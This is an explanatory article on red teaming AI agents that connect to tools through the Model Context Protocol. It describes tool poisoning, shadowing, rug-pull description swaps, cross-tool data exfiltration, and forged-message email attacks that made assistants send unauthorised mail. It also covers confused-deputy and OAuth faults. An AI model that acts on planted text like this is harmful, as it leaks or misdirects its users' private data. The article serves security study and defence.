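# Red teaming AI agents through their tool protocols

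## How agents use tools, and what a chat test covers

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, over one or more steps. A tool is any function that a program offers to the model, such as searching a mailbox or creating a calendar entry. The model only produces a structured request, called a tool call, that names the function and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software around the model then runs the function and returns the result. Red teaming is testing a system by attacking it, under its owner's authority or the tester's own, to find and fix faults.

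The familiar way to red team a language model is to chat with it and check whether its replies contain something they should not. An agent gives an attacker more to work with, because it reads text that neither its user nor its developer wrote, and its output can move files, send messages and transfer money. Whether good behaviour in chat carries over to an agent depends partly on how the model connects to its tools. A growing number of agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

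MCP is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connector for every pairing of application and data source. According to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), the idea dates to the summer of 2024, when Soria Parra pitched it to Justin Spahr-Summers, a fellow engineer at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic released the protocol that November, and the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, has hosted it since December 2025.

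Use of MCP has grown fast. Developers downloaded its software kits more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, by Soria Parra and Delimarsky's count, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but tool calls have also risen. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory held over 950 servers in July, with millions of daily users.

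The full population of servers is far larger and mostly obscure. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, an aggregator's page, draws on a catalogue that held 78,140 listings on 5 December 2026. Only 24,806 had a measurable install count, and ten listings accounted for about 65% of all measured installs. A survey of faulty servers could therefore give a very different picture from a survey of exposed users.

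### One request from start to finish

MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or on a company's computers elsewhere. It can also offer resources (data such as file contents) and prompts (reusable templates). The host creates one client for each server, and the client is a connector inside the host that links the two.

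Suppose Dana wants an assistant to book a half-hour meeting next week with a colleague, Omar. Dana has already connected the assistant to a calendar server and an email server.

Before Dana types anything, each client requests a list of tools from its server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a display title, a schema defining the arguments the tool accepts, and a description. The description is free text in which the server's author explains what the tool does and when to use it. The host merges the lists into one registry for the model. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes this step in detail. In the simplest design, the host copies every description into the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output.

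The host then adds Dana's message to the context. The model produces a call to the calendar's lookup tool, with Omar's name and next week's dates as arguments. The host intercepts the call, identifies which server offers that tool, and passes the call through the matching client. The calendar server finds the free slots, using the access Dana granted when connecting it, and returns them as text. The host appends this text to the context and runs the model again. Now the model calls the tool that creates an event. A confirmation comes back along the same path, and the model writes a message telling Dana that the meeting is on Tuesday at ten.

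Nothing went wrong here, but the model read text written by several people. Dana wrote the request, the developers of the two servers wrote the tool descriptions, and anyone able to send Dana an invitation could have written titles and notes in the calendar's results. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when a third party places instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else, and tool poisoning when those instructions are in a tool's description or other metadata.

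The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the host enforces this boundary. The rule limits what servers receive, but not what the model reads. The model's context contains both the email server's descriptions and the calendar's results, so text from one server can influence a call to the other. In a March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), the maintainers concluded that risk is a property of the session rather than of any single server, because users routinely combine tools from several servers.

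Dana may or may not see a confirmation box before the assistant creates the event. Tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the context. *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that governs them, recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call and that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. Because these are only recommendations, whoever builds the host decides whether to follow them.

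Hosts also differ in how much text they give the model. With hundreds of tools, the descriptions alone can take up some 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The Model Context Protocol's guidance for client developers therefore recommends loading descriptions only when a task needs them, which reduces the total to about 2,000 tokens in its example. The guidance also covers a mode in which the model writes a short script that calls several tools, the host runs the script in an isolated environment, and only the final output returns to the model's context. Both techniques save money, but they also change which outside text the model reads, so the same model with the same servers may be exposed to a planted instruction in one host and not in another.

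### The July 2026 revision and neighbouring channels

On 28 July 2026 the maintainers published the largest revision of MCP since its launch. The main change is that it removes sessions. Under the previous revision, of November 2025, a client connecting to a remote server began with a handshake, received a session identifier and attached it to every later request. According to the Model Context Protocol's release-candidate notes, this tied the client to the running copy of the server that had issued the identifier. Each request now contains everything needed to process it, so any copy can answer. A server that needs to keep state between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier in its result, and the model passes that identifier back as an argument in the next call. Some of the state that was held in the connection, where the model could not see it, therefore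 now passes through the model's context.

Clients can now cache tool lists. Each list specifies how long it remains valid, five minutes in the documentation's example, and whether shared intermediaries may store it. A client can keep using its copy until that time runs out or the server announces a change. Servers may still change their tools at any time, but they send announcements only to subscribed clients, and delivery is not guaranteed.

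The revision also deprecated sampling, a feature that let a server request text from the client application's model. With sampling, developers didn't have to connect their servers to a model themselves, and a server could send its own prompts to the user's model. According to the release announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026), sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, so testers have to account for it until at least the summer of 2027.

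None of the changes listed in the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) stops a server's descriptions and results from entering the model's context. Since July, servers have also been able to add text to the context by publishing skills, which are written guidance on longer tasks that Claude loads when it needs them. According to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), the feature is a beta, on by default for several individual plans, and skills update whenever the server does, without the user installing anything.

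Outside text also reaches agents through other channels. With plain function calling, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, the application's developer usually writes the tool definitions, so the descriptions come from a trusted author even when the results do not. In Agent2Agent, an open protocol for messages between agents, the outside text comes from another agent. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, lets a site offer its functions and forms as tools to an agent in the visitor's browser, so the owner of every participating site writes tool descriptions. It entered public trials in Chrome 149, according to InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026). Coding agents also read instruction files, which are plain documents inside a software project that explain how to work on it, so anyone who can change the project can write text that the agent will read.

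### What a chat test measures

A chat-based evaluation sends a model messages as a user would and scores the text of its replies. In a typical safety test, the tester submits requests that the model should refuse, either plainly or disguised, and people or another model judge whether each reply provided the requested content. The result is the share of those requests for which the model wrote something it should have withheld.

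In a chat test, the tester plays a user with bad intentions. In a test through a tool protocol, the user is innocent and the tester more often plays an outsider, such as the author of a server or a stranger who can get text into something a tool returns. A chat attacker writes the user's message, which the model has good reason to treat as a request, but an outsider can only leave text in a tool description, a result or an error message and wait for the host to add it to the context.

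An agent does harm through its actions, so a grader who reads only its replies can misjudge an attack. If Dana's assistant forwards a private calendar to a stranger and then reports that the meeting is booked, the grader will find nothing wrong. The grader can also count a failed attack as a success, because a model may say it will follow a planted instruction and then issue a call that fails or that the host blocks. The tester therefore has to record the calls and, for a firm result, inspect what changed in the mailbox or the file store.

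A protocol test takes much more work than a chat test, which needs only prompts, access to a model and a grader. For a protocol test, someone has to choose or build a host, connect servers to it, fill accounts with invented data, write innocent tasks, plant the hostile text, log every call, and restore everything to its starting state before the next run. Any of these choices can change the outcome, so the result applies to the whole setup, even when it is reported under the model's name alone.

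### Misuse and hijacking

People use "attacking an agent" to mean either misuse or hijacking. In misuse, the user wants the harm, as when someone tells an agent to find a person's home address and send threats. In hijacking, the user wants something innocent, but a third party's text diverts the agent.

A model resists misuse by recognising harmful requests and refusing them, and a chat test of refusals measures this skill. In a hijacking, the request may not look harmful. Forwarding a calendar to an outside address is normal if the user asked for it, but it is an attack if the instruction came from the notes in somebody's invitation. The agent has to keep track of who asked for what, and a model that is excellent at refusing dangerous requests could still be poor at this.

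A user can misuse a model, and a third party can hijack it, whether or not it has tools. For example, a third party can hijack a chatbot without tools through a document that the user pastes in for a summary. A study that compares a model's refusal rate on harmful chat requests with its failure rate on poisoned tool descriptions changes both the attacker and the interface, so a gap between the two rates cannot be attributed to either change alone. To measure how tools affect refusals, a tester has to give the same model the same harmful request with and without tools.

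### Attack success rate

The main result is usually the attack success rate, the share of scored attempts in which the attacker achieved the goal. Studies can choose which attempts to score and how to define success.

In a hypothetical test, a tester plants text in a calendar invitation to get the agent to send a private document to an outside address, then runs 20 innocent tasks ten times each. In 50 of the 200 runs, the agent finishes its task without opening the invitation. In the other 150, it reads the planted text. It states that it will send the document in 75 of those runs and issues the tool call in 60 of the 75. The document arrives in only 30 runs, because in the other 30 the agent gets the address wrong or the host blocks the call.

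| What counts as success | Runs | Share of all 200 runs | Share of the 150 runs in which the agent read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent states that it will send the document | 75 | 37.5% | 50% |
| The agent issues the call | 60 | 30% | 40% |
| The document arrives | 30 | 15% | 20% |

Counting tasks instead of runs gives a different success rate. If the 30 deliveries fell in 12 of the 20 tasks, the attack worked at least once on 60% of the tasks. Each of these figures is correct, but they suit different purposes. A company deciding whether to release the product needs the share of all runs in which documents actually leave. A researcher comparing models should count only the runs in which the model read the text, since a model that never opened the invitation had no attack to resist. The 60% matters to an attacker who can try ten times.

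A low attack success rate can also come from incompetence. On the strictest criterion, a weak model that gets the address wrong looks safer than a strong one that gets it right, but this apparent safety would disappear as the model improved. Testers can check for this by reporting how often the agent completes the user's own task. The rate also describes only the attacks that the tester tried, and an adversary who rewrites the text after each failure may do much better. If attacks succeed in 15% of 200 independent runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 21%, and the range is wider if the ten repeats of a task tend to succeed or fail together.

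## How text from a tool server can steer an agent

Anyone can work out from the MCP specification, without running an attack, where a server's text enters the model's context and which decisions it could affect. The text enters mainly through tool descriptions, parameter descriptions, and the results of tool calls.

The tool description matters most while the model is choosing what to do. The model reads it alongside the user's request, so a false description can lead it to pick the wrong tool or take steps the task doesn't need. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), points out that the protocol does not check this text. A host can't strip out everything that reads like an instruction, because honest descriptions contain instructions too. For example, the MCP specification advises developers to state in a tool's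 description how long a shopping basket lasts, so that the model knows this before creating one.

After the model picks a tool, it fills in the arguments using the parameter descriptions in the tool's schema, such as "City name or zip code" for a weather tool. A hostile server can add an unneeded parameter and describe it as a field for private information, which the model may then send in a call that looks ordinary. This is much easier to catch if the host shows the user every argument in full before sending the call.

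A tool's results arrive after a call and influence the agent's next step. Their text may come from the server's author or from a stranger whose email or web page the server fetched. Error messages are results too, and the specification recommends that clients pass them to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. A false error therefore reaches the model just as it is about to revise its call. Clients should also validate results before passing them to the model, but checking a result against a schema only tests its form. It can confirm that a temperature is a number, but not that a sentence in a text field is true.

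### Before the first call

An MCP tool can affect an agent before anyone uses it, according to *Jumping the line*, which the security firm Trail of Bits published in April 2025. Once the client has connected, the tool descriptions are in the model's context and can affect everything the model writes, including its calls to other tools.

Suppose Dana, whose assistant already has a calendar server and an email server, adds a third server that converts units. Its description contains the false claim that the email tool must send all mail through a particular outside address. When Dana asks the assistant to email Omar, the model reads the converter's description along with her request and may put the outside address in its call to the email tool. If it does, the email server sends the message there. The converter never ran, so Dana had no chance to refuse it, and the log shows only a call to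 the email server, which she trusts.

The host kept the servers apart, as the protocol intends, so the converter never received Dana's message or the email server's data. But the model read text from both servers, and the converter's text influenced how it used the email server. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this kind of interference, which it calls shadowing, on the code editor Cursor in April 2025.

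An agent can also confuse tools from different servers that share a name, such as "search", because the specification calls for unique names only within a server. It recommends that clients distinguish such tools, for instance by adding a prefix, and advises against relying on the name a server gives itself. A host that assigns its own labels avoids this confusion, but one server's description can still contain claims about another's tool.

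Hosts that load tool descriptions only when a task needs them expose the model to fewer descriptions. Dana's request to send an email might never cause the host to load the converter's description. If it does, the model still reads the description before anyone decides whether to call the tool.

### What the user approves

A user can approve a server when installing it, a tool when it first appears, or a single call. None of these approvals necessarily shows the user the tool's full description, since a host can list only the tools' display titles. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which introduced the term tool poisoning, describes this gap as part of the attack, in which the model reads the complete description while the user typically sees a simplified version. The company recommends showing users the text that the model reads.

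Approving each call helps only if the user can see what is wrong with it. Dana could catch the false address if the confirmation box displayed it, but some boxes hide the arguments. Even a complete display may not help with technical work. Trail of Bits notes that people often use an assistant for tasks at the edge of their expertise, where they would struggle to spot a harmful addition to a command. Several coding tools also let users turn confirmation off.

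Servers can attach labels called annotations to their tools, including one for tools that only read data. A client might let a read-only tool run without asking the user. But a hostile server can put that label on a tool that deletes files, so the specification requires clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. MCP's maintainers reported on the protocol's blog in March 2026 that, in practice, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. The user's decision to install a server therefore largely determines whether the client trusts its annotations.

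A user's approval of a tool can also go out of date. A server can offer a harmless description, wait for the user to accept it, and then replace it with a malicious one, which is often called a "rug pull". The result is ordinary tool poisoning, from a server that may have passed an honest review. Servers need to be able to change their tools so that developers can fix mistakes and add features, but the specification's rules for tools don't require a client to ask the user again when a description changes.

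The July 2026 revision forbids servers from varying the tool list between connections or as a side effect of other requests. The list may still vary with the caller's credentials, so that users see only the tools they have permission to use. A malicious server can ignore these rules, and a client can't tell from its own copy of the list what the server is sending to other clients.

Invariant Labs recommend pinning, in which the client stores a checksum of the approved description and compares it with each new version. A checksum is a short value computed from the text, and almost any edit changes it. Pinning is a good defence against silent replacement, but not against a description that was hostile from the start. It also doesn't cover results, which are supposed to differ from call to call, or a remote server whose code changes while its description stays the same.

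### When safe tools form an unsafe set

In cross-tool exfiltration, an agent reads private data through one tool and sends it out through another. This can happen even when both tools work as described. In June 2025, the developer Simon Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for the conditions that allow it, which are that the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world.

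For example, an agent might have a tool A that reads the user's files, a tool B that reads customer reviews from a fixed source, and a tool C that posts messages on a public board.

| Tools in the session | Private data | Text from strangers | Way out | What a stranger could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Yes | No | Mislead the agent about the files, but not receive them |
| A and C | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing, having no way to reach the agent |
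| B and C | No | Yes | Yes | Make the agent post something, but nothing private |
| A, B and C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Make the agent read a file and post it |

An attacker can steal a file this way only when one context includes a tool that reads private files, a tool that reads strangers' reviews, and a tool that posts. A reviewer who checked each tool alone, or even each pair, would miss the danger. Adding a tool can complete this set but never undo it, so an agent tends to become more exposed as it gains tools. The user can remove the danger by dropping any one of the three, or the host can block posting once the agent has read both a private file and a stranger's review.

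An email tool can meet all three conditions by itself, because a mailbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send from it. The maintainers similarly say that if a tool can run any command on the user's computer, one planted instruction is enough to cause a leak, whether the tool came through MCP or the host's developer built it in.

Tool poisoning also changes which tools in the table are enough for an attack. If a hostile developer wrote tool C, its description is untrusted text, so A and C are enough. Connecting any untrusted server meets the second condition before the agent fetches any outside document.

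A host could look for dangerous sets of tools automatically if every tool had a reliable label for each condition. GitHub and OpenAI have proposed annotations for trust and sensitivity, which the Model Context Protocol interest group on annotations still listed as a draft in spring 2026. Such labels could miss a case in Shen and colleagues' catalogue, where an agent infers a private fact from several individually innocuous sources, because no single tool would deserve the "private" label. The three conditions also concern only data theft. To destroy data, an attacker only needs the agent to read hostile text while it has a tool that can delete something.

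### Three weaknesses in the specification

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) argues that some of MCP's weaknesses lie in the specification itself, so a server's developer can't fix them by writing better code. The paper was published in January 2026 but analyses the December 2024 specification. It also measures attacks, but its analysis of the design can be judged separately from those measurements. The July 2026 revision of the specification affects each of the paper's three points differently.

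They first argue that servers declare their own capabilities and a client has no independent way to check them. Their example is a server that first claims only to offer data and later sends prompts to the user's model. This fits the current protocol poorly, because under the Model Context Protocol architecture the client declares whether it supports such prompts, and both sides must respect what has been declared. The broader criticism still holds, because a server writes its own name, descriptions and annotations, and the list of changes published by the Model Context Protocol (2026) includes no way to verify them. That revision tightens the login process, which helps a client avoid giving credentials to the wrong service, but it doesn't establish that a tool does what its description claims.

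Maloyan and Namiot propose certificates in which a recognised authority vouches for a server's capabilities. They acknowledge that a server with a valid certificate could still return malicious content.

Sampling lets a server request text from the user's model. A server could label its prompt as coming from the user, and the specification did not require the host to show the prompt's true source. Maloyan and Namiot examined three hosts, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, and found that none visually distinguished these prompts from the user's own. The protocol's November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires users to approve sampling requests and gives them control over the prompt, but states that the protocol can't enforce its own security principles.

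The July revision narrows this weakness considerably. A server can now send a sampling request only in its reply to a call from the client, which then decides whether to continue. In *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis published by the security company Akamai before the release, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri list unsolicited server prompts among the risks that the revision eliminates. They also warn that it leaves more of the protection to individual developers.

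A prompt that arrives inside a reply can still be hostile. Sampling will also stay in the protocol until at least the summer of 2027, or longer if the maintainers choose, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026). Servers and clients on older versions of the protocol will keep the old behaviour until someone updates them.

Maloyan and Namiot's third point, the lack of isolation between servers, still holds almost entirely. The model's context still mixes text from all servers without tracking where each piece came from. The current specification makes the host responsible for keeping servers apart, so their statement that it defines no boundaries between servers is too strong. But that boundary covers only what servers can access, and Dana's converter did its damage without accessing anything.

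Completely isolating servers from one another would remove much of the reason for connecting several. Maloyan and Namiot give the example of an agent that reads a configuration file through one server and then queries a database through another. The query depends on the result of the first call, so a strict ban on passing data between servers would stop the task. They accept that the designers chose to let tools work together, but argue that the user should have to consent before data crosses between servers.

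### Could a better model solve the problem?

All of these attacks depend on the model acting on text it should have treated with suspicion. Developers try to separate instructions from data by putting markers around outside text, so that the model obeys the user and only reads the rest. These markers can fail because the model processes the whole context as text, markers included, so carefully written content can weaken or bypass them (*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, 2026). Operating systems enforce a separation between instructions and data, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current methods for language models as "best-effort heuristics".

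Training might make the separation more reliable, but *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that this wouldn't be enough, because an attack doesn't have to contain an instruction. For example, an email can claim that the user has already approved a reply. The claim is an attack if it is false, but if it is true, the user may want the agent to reply.

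Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting, such as who may send what to whom and on what conditions. A doctor may pass a patient's records to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. An agent has to make similar judgements using claims that it often can't check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow looks legitimate, and that a defender who tightens the rules will block legitimate flows.

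They prove a narrower version. Suppose an agent has exactly the same information in two situations, including its history and the results of any checks. In one, sending a document is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has made everything look the same to the agent, and sending it is wrong. Let p be the probability that the agent sends the document. Since the agent can't tell the situations apart, p is the same in both. It makes a mistake with probability p in the attack and 1 − p in the honest case. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or higher. An agent that falls for the attack 10% of the time will refuse 90% of the honest requests that look identical.

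The proof is correct, but its importance depends almost entirely on whether such pairs of situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say the theorem doesn't show that every deployment contains one. An agent can tell the two situations apart if it has a trusted check, such as asking the user, verifying a digital signature, or looking in the user's sent mail for the approval that an email claims to quote. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers have an open-ended supply of claims, while each check covers only some of them. That is plausible for an assistant with a wide range of tasks and nobody to ask, but much less convincing for an agent that does one narrow job and can consult a reliable record.

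The theorem also doesn't determine how often an agent makes mistakes overall, so an agent that "may always fall" for attacks could still fall for them rarely. If one in 1,000 requests that look alike is an attack, an agent that always complies with them is wrong 0.1% of the time. That rate could still be unacceptable if a single mistake does serious harm, and attackers choose how many requests to send.

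Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how easily an attacker can create a convincing context. They targeted an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 150 scenarios where the user had asked for something that did not involve sending mail. The original hostile emails made the assistant send a message in 0.67% of cases. A second copy of the model then wrote new emails and revised them in response to feedback, with up to 15 attempts in each of three independent runs. Its first email worked in 61.4% of cases, and at least one attempt succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, according to the November 2026 version of the paper. Without further changes, 92.6% of the best emails also worked on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4.

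These numbers are alarming, but the way the attacks succeeded weakens the case for impossibility. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. Software with access to the real messages could often detect the forgery, so many of these cases were indistinguishable only because the assistant had no way to check. The test also told the assistant to act without asking the user, which removed another check.

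A further experiment in the paper supports the same conclusion. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised message to an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6 scenarios, compared with 34 for GPT-5.4 and 65 for GPT-5.2. Much of the ambiguity came from the user not having said whether external messages needed approval. When the user stated that they did, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

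### Limits outside the model

The most practical reply to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian is that a system doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement. If the host gives an agent no way to send data out, the agent can't leak a file, even if a planted instruction has misled it. In their Model Context Protocol post, the maintainers say that anyone who needs a guarantee against exfiltration should use network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted access).

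Such a limit is consistent with the theorem. It sets p to zero, so the agent never sends the document, which stops the attack but also fails the honest request. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the honest case comes up. Dana's assistant doesn't need to send documents to strangers when it books a meeting, so the limit hardly affects her. A sales assistant that writes to new customers all day would be useless under the same rule.

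More specific rules can reduce this drawback. A host might allow messages to people already in Dana's address book and ask her about anyone else. Part of the decision then depends on a record that the attacker hopefully can't change, instead of on the model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves recommend combining the model's reasoning with a separate layer that verifies claims. Their argument is therefore strongest against a fully autonomous agent with broad permissions and considerably weaker against one with firm limits.

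Limits on an agent's actions also fail to prevent some harms, because they control where information goes without ensuring that it is true. An agent that can only write a summary for Dana can still write a false one, and an agent that may email Omar can still send him something misleading.

Design analysis can't determine how often any of these attacks succeeds. The specification shows a path from a converter's description to a misdirected email, but a given model may ignore the false claim, and a given host may never load it. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's first experiment, the attack success rate rose from below 1% to almost 97% as the emails changed and the assistant's design stayed the same. Most of the rise came with the attacker's first attempts.

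## The confused deputy: misuse of an agent's authority

Dana's unit converter had no access to her email, but it could still misdirect her messages because the assistant had her permission to send mail and the converter's author supplied the address. Programmers call software in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it holds authority on someone's behalf and a less privileged party leads it to misuse that authority.

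### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper that tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept a statistics file in SYSX that recorded which language features people used. So that the compiler could update this file, Tymshare's staff gave it a home files license, which let it write to any file in SYSX.

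The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler passed that name to the operating system. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

| File | Who named it | Whose right should have counted | Whose right allowed the write |
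|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics file | The compiler's developers | The compiler's | The compiler's |
| The user's own output file | The user | The user's | The user's |
| Billing file | The user | The user's, which did not cover it | The compiler's |

The permission check gave the correct answer about the compiler, but it should have checked the user. The compiler had one right from the user and another from its license, and it had no way to specify which right applied to a particular write.

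Hardy rejects several obvious fixes. The compiler can't refuse to write outside the user's directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse to write in SYSX, because some users may have a right to write there. Blocking the billing file by name would protect only that file, and someone would have to block each new sensitive file as it appeared. The code for debugging output was correct when its developers wrote it and became unsafe only when the compiler received its license.

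Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose which of its two rights to use. Some applications soon needed more than two, and files weren't the only things that needed protecting.

The compiler's license is a form of ambient authority, which a program exercises just by running, without specifying which right it relies on for each action. Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file and so could not pass one to the compiler. The compiler would use a separate capability of its own to write to the statistics file.

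### When sign-in software is the deputy

In an agent system, the confused deputy can be the software that signs users in or the model itself. The sign-in case is closer to the Tymshare case, and developers can fix it with ordinary code.

Remote MCP servers that restrict access generally use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without being given the password. Dana's client sends her browser to an authorization server, which signs her in and asks for her consent. The browser returns to the client with a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client then attaches the token to its requests.

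Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how this can go wrong when a proxy sits between many MCP clients and one outside service. Suppose the service is a document store, and the proxy uses the same client identifier there for every client. When Dana connects her assistant through the proxy, she gives consent at the store, which sets a cookie in her browser so that she isn't asked again. Later, an attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gets Dana to follow a link that starts a sign-in for it. The request carries the proxy's identifier and Dana's browser sends the cookie, so the store skips the consent screen. The attacker's client receives the authorization code, which gives it access to Dana's documents.

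Dana had consented to her own assistant, but the store recorded her consent for the whole proxy. Only the proxy could tell the two clients apart, and it never checked whether Dana had approved the new one. The guidance therefore requires a proxy to record which clients each user has approved and to check that record before sending anyone to the store. The proxy's consent page must name the client, list the permissions requested and show the address that will receive the result.

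The attack also depends on the shared identifier, the store's cookie and open registration of new clients. The proxy's operator may be unable to change the identifier or the cookie, because the store may not support separate identifiers and controls its own cookies. The operator can fix the problem alone by requiring consent for each client.

Another sign-in fault is token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token that wasn't issued for it and forwards it to another service. That service may treat the token as already checked by the MCP server, and its logs may show the request as coming from the wrong party. Passthrough can also bypass limits and monitoring that depend on the token's intended recipient. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use it at the others.

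MCP's rules forbid token passthrough and require audience binding, which means each token must specify its intended recipient. The client states which server it wants a token for, the authorization server writes that into the token, and any other server must reject the token. An MCP server that needs an outside service must obtain a separate token for that service. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the full benefit depends on the authorization server supporting audience binding, but clients must specify the intended server whether or not it does.

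A token bound in this way resembles a capability because it both identifies a server and grants access to it. But it doesn't identify a particular message or file, so Dana's token for the email server may cover every message she could send.

### How MCP's authorization rules changed

The first version of MCP had no authorization rules; Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) left clients and servers to negotiate their own. The maintainers added a framework based on OAuth in March 2025 and have revised it three times since.

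| Revision | Main changes | Effect on sign-in software as deputy | Effect on the model as deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization rules in the core protocol | None | None |
| March 2025 | Optional OAuth framework; labels for read-only and destructive tools | Standard sign-in, but proxies can still confuse clients | Slight, since a hostile server can mislabel its tools |
| June 2025 | Separate authorization servers; clients must request tokens for a named server | Direct | None |
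| November 2025 | A new way to identify clients; permissions requested as needed | Direct | Indirect, by leaving fewer rights to misuse |
| July 2026 | Check of who issued a sign-in response; credentials tied to their issuer | Direct | None |

The March 2025 rules of the Model Context Protocol (2025) let an MCP server send users to a third party to sign in and then issue its own tokens, the arrangement behind the proxy case. They didn't yet require tokens to name their recipient. According to Parecki's (2025) summary, the June revision moved signing users in and issuing tokens to a dedicated authorization server. The revision also required clients to specify which server they wanted a token for, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens meant for others.

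In November 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) began to favour identifying each client by the web address of a public file that describes it. Open registration became a fallback, and the July 2026 revision deprecated it, although it still works. The new system still needs consent for each client, and it has its own weakness, because an attacker's program on the user's machine can impersonate a legitimate client so that the consent screen shows a familiar name.

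The November rules also helped limit what a misled model could do. A client should start with the permissions it needs and request more when a server refuses a call for lack of permission. However, if the server doesn't specify what a task requires, the client asks for every permission on the server's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal, but the server's developer decides what goes on it.

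The issuer check in the July 2026 revision addresses a different sign-in fault, the mix-up attack. Dana's client might work with a dozen authorization servers, one of which belongs to an attacker. The client receives a code from a legitimate authorization server, mistakes it for one from the attacker's server, and sends it there. The client is the deputy here because it gives away access it obtained for Dana. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, these attacks are a bigger problem for MCP because one client commonly connects to many servers.

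Lauber (2026) proposed the remedy in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*. Before sending Dana to sign in, the client records which authorization server it expects a response from. It then compares the recorded server with the issuer named in the response and stops if they don't match exactly. OAuth also allows the client to solve this by using a different return address for each authorization server, but the file that identifies an MCP client is static and can't list an address for each one.

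The check still has a gap because clients must verify the issuer only if the response names one, and authorization servers are advised but not required to name themselves. Lauber kept this optional because many servers don't yet do it. The maintainers expect a future version to make clients reject responses without an issuer.

None of this necessarily applies to a server on Dana's own computer. Under both the March and November 2025 rules, authorization was optional, and local servers were supposed to take their credentials from the environment, the settings they receive at startup. Unless the host isolates it, a local server also runs with the client's privileges, which gives it ambient authority much like that of Tymshare's compiler.

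### When the model is the deputy

Suppose Dana signs in and her assistant receives a token for the email server. A stranger's calendar invitation then leads the model to forward her private calendar. The email server receives a genuine token, issued for that server, from a client Dana approved. Every sign-in check passes because none of them covers why the model made the call.

A developer could add a check between the model and the tool, but some common software doesn't include one by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The first two are frameworks for building agents, and the third connects agents to a payment service. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can use, but by default none checks the values in a call, such as who receives a payment,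 against a policy that blocks anything unauthorised.

Mellafe Zuvic then gave LangChain a prepared call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it against a simulated payment system because the tool existed and the arguments had the right form. The test shows that an agent built on LangChain's defaults has nothing to stop such a call once the model makes it. It doesn't show how often a model would make one, since the call was written in advance. It also isn't evidence of a bug in LangChain, because developers can add their own checks.

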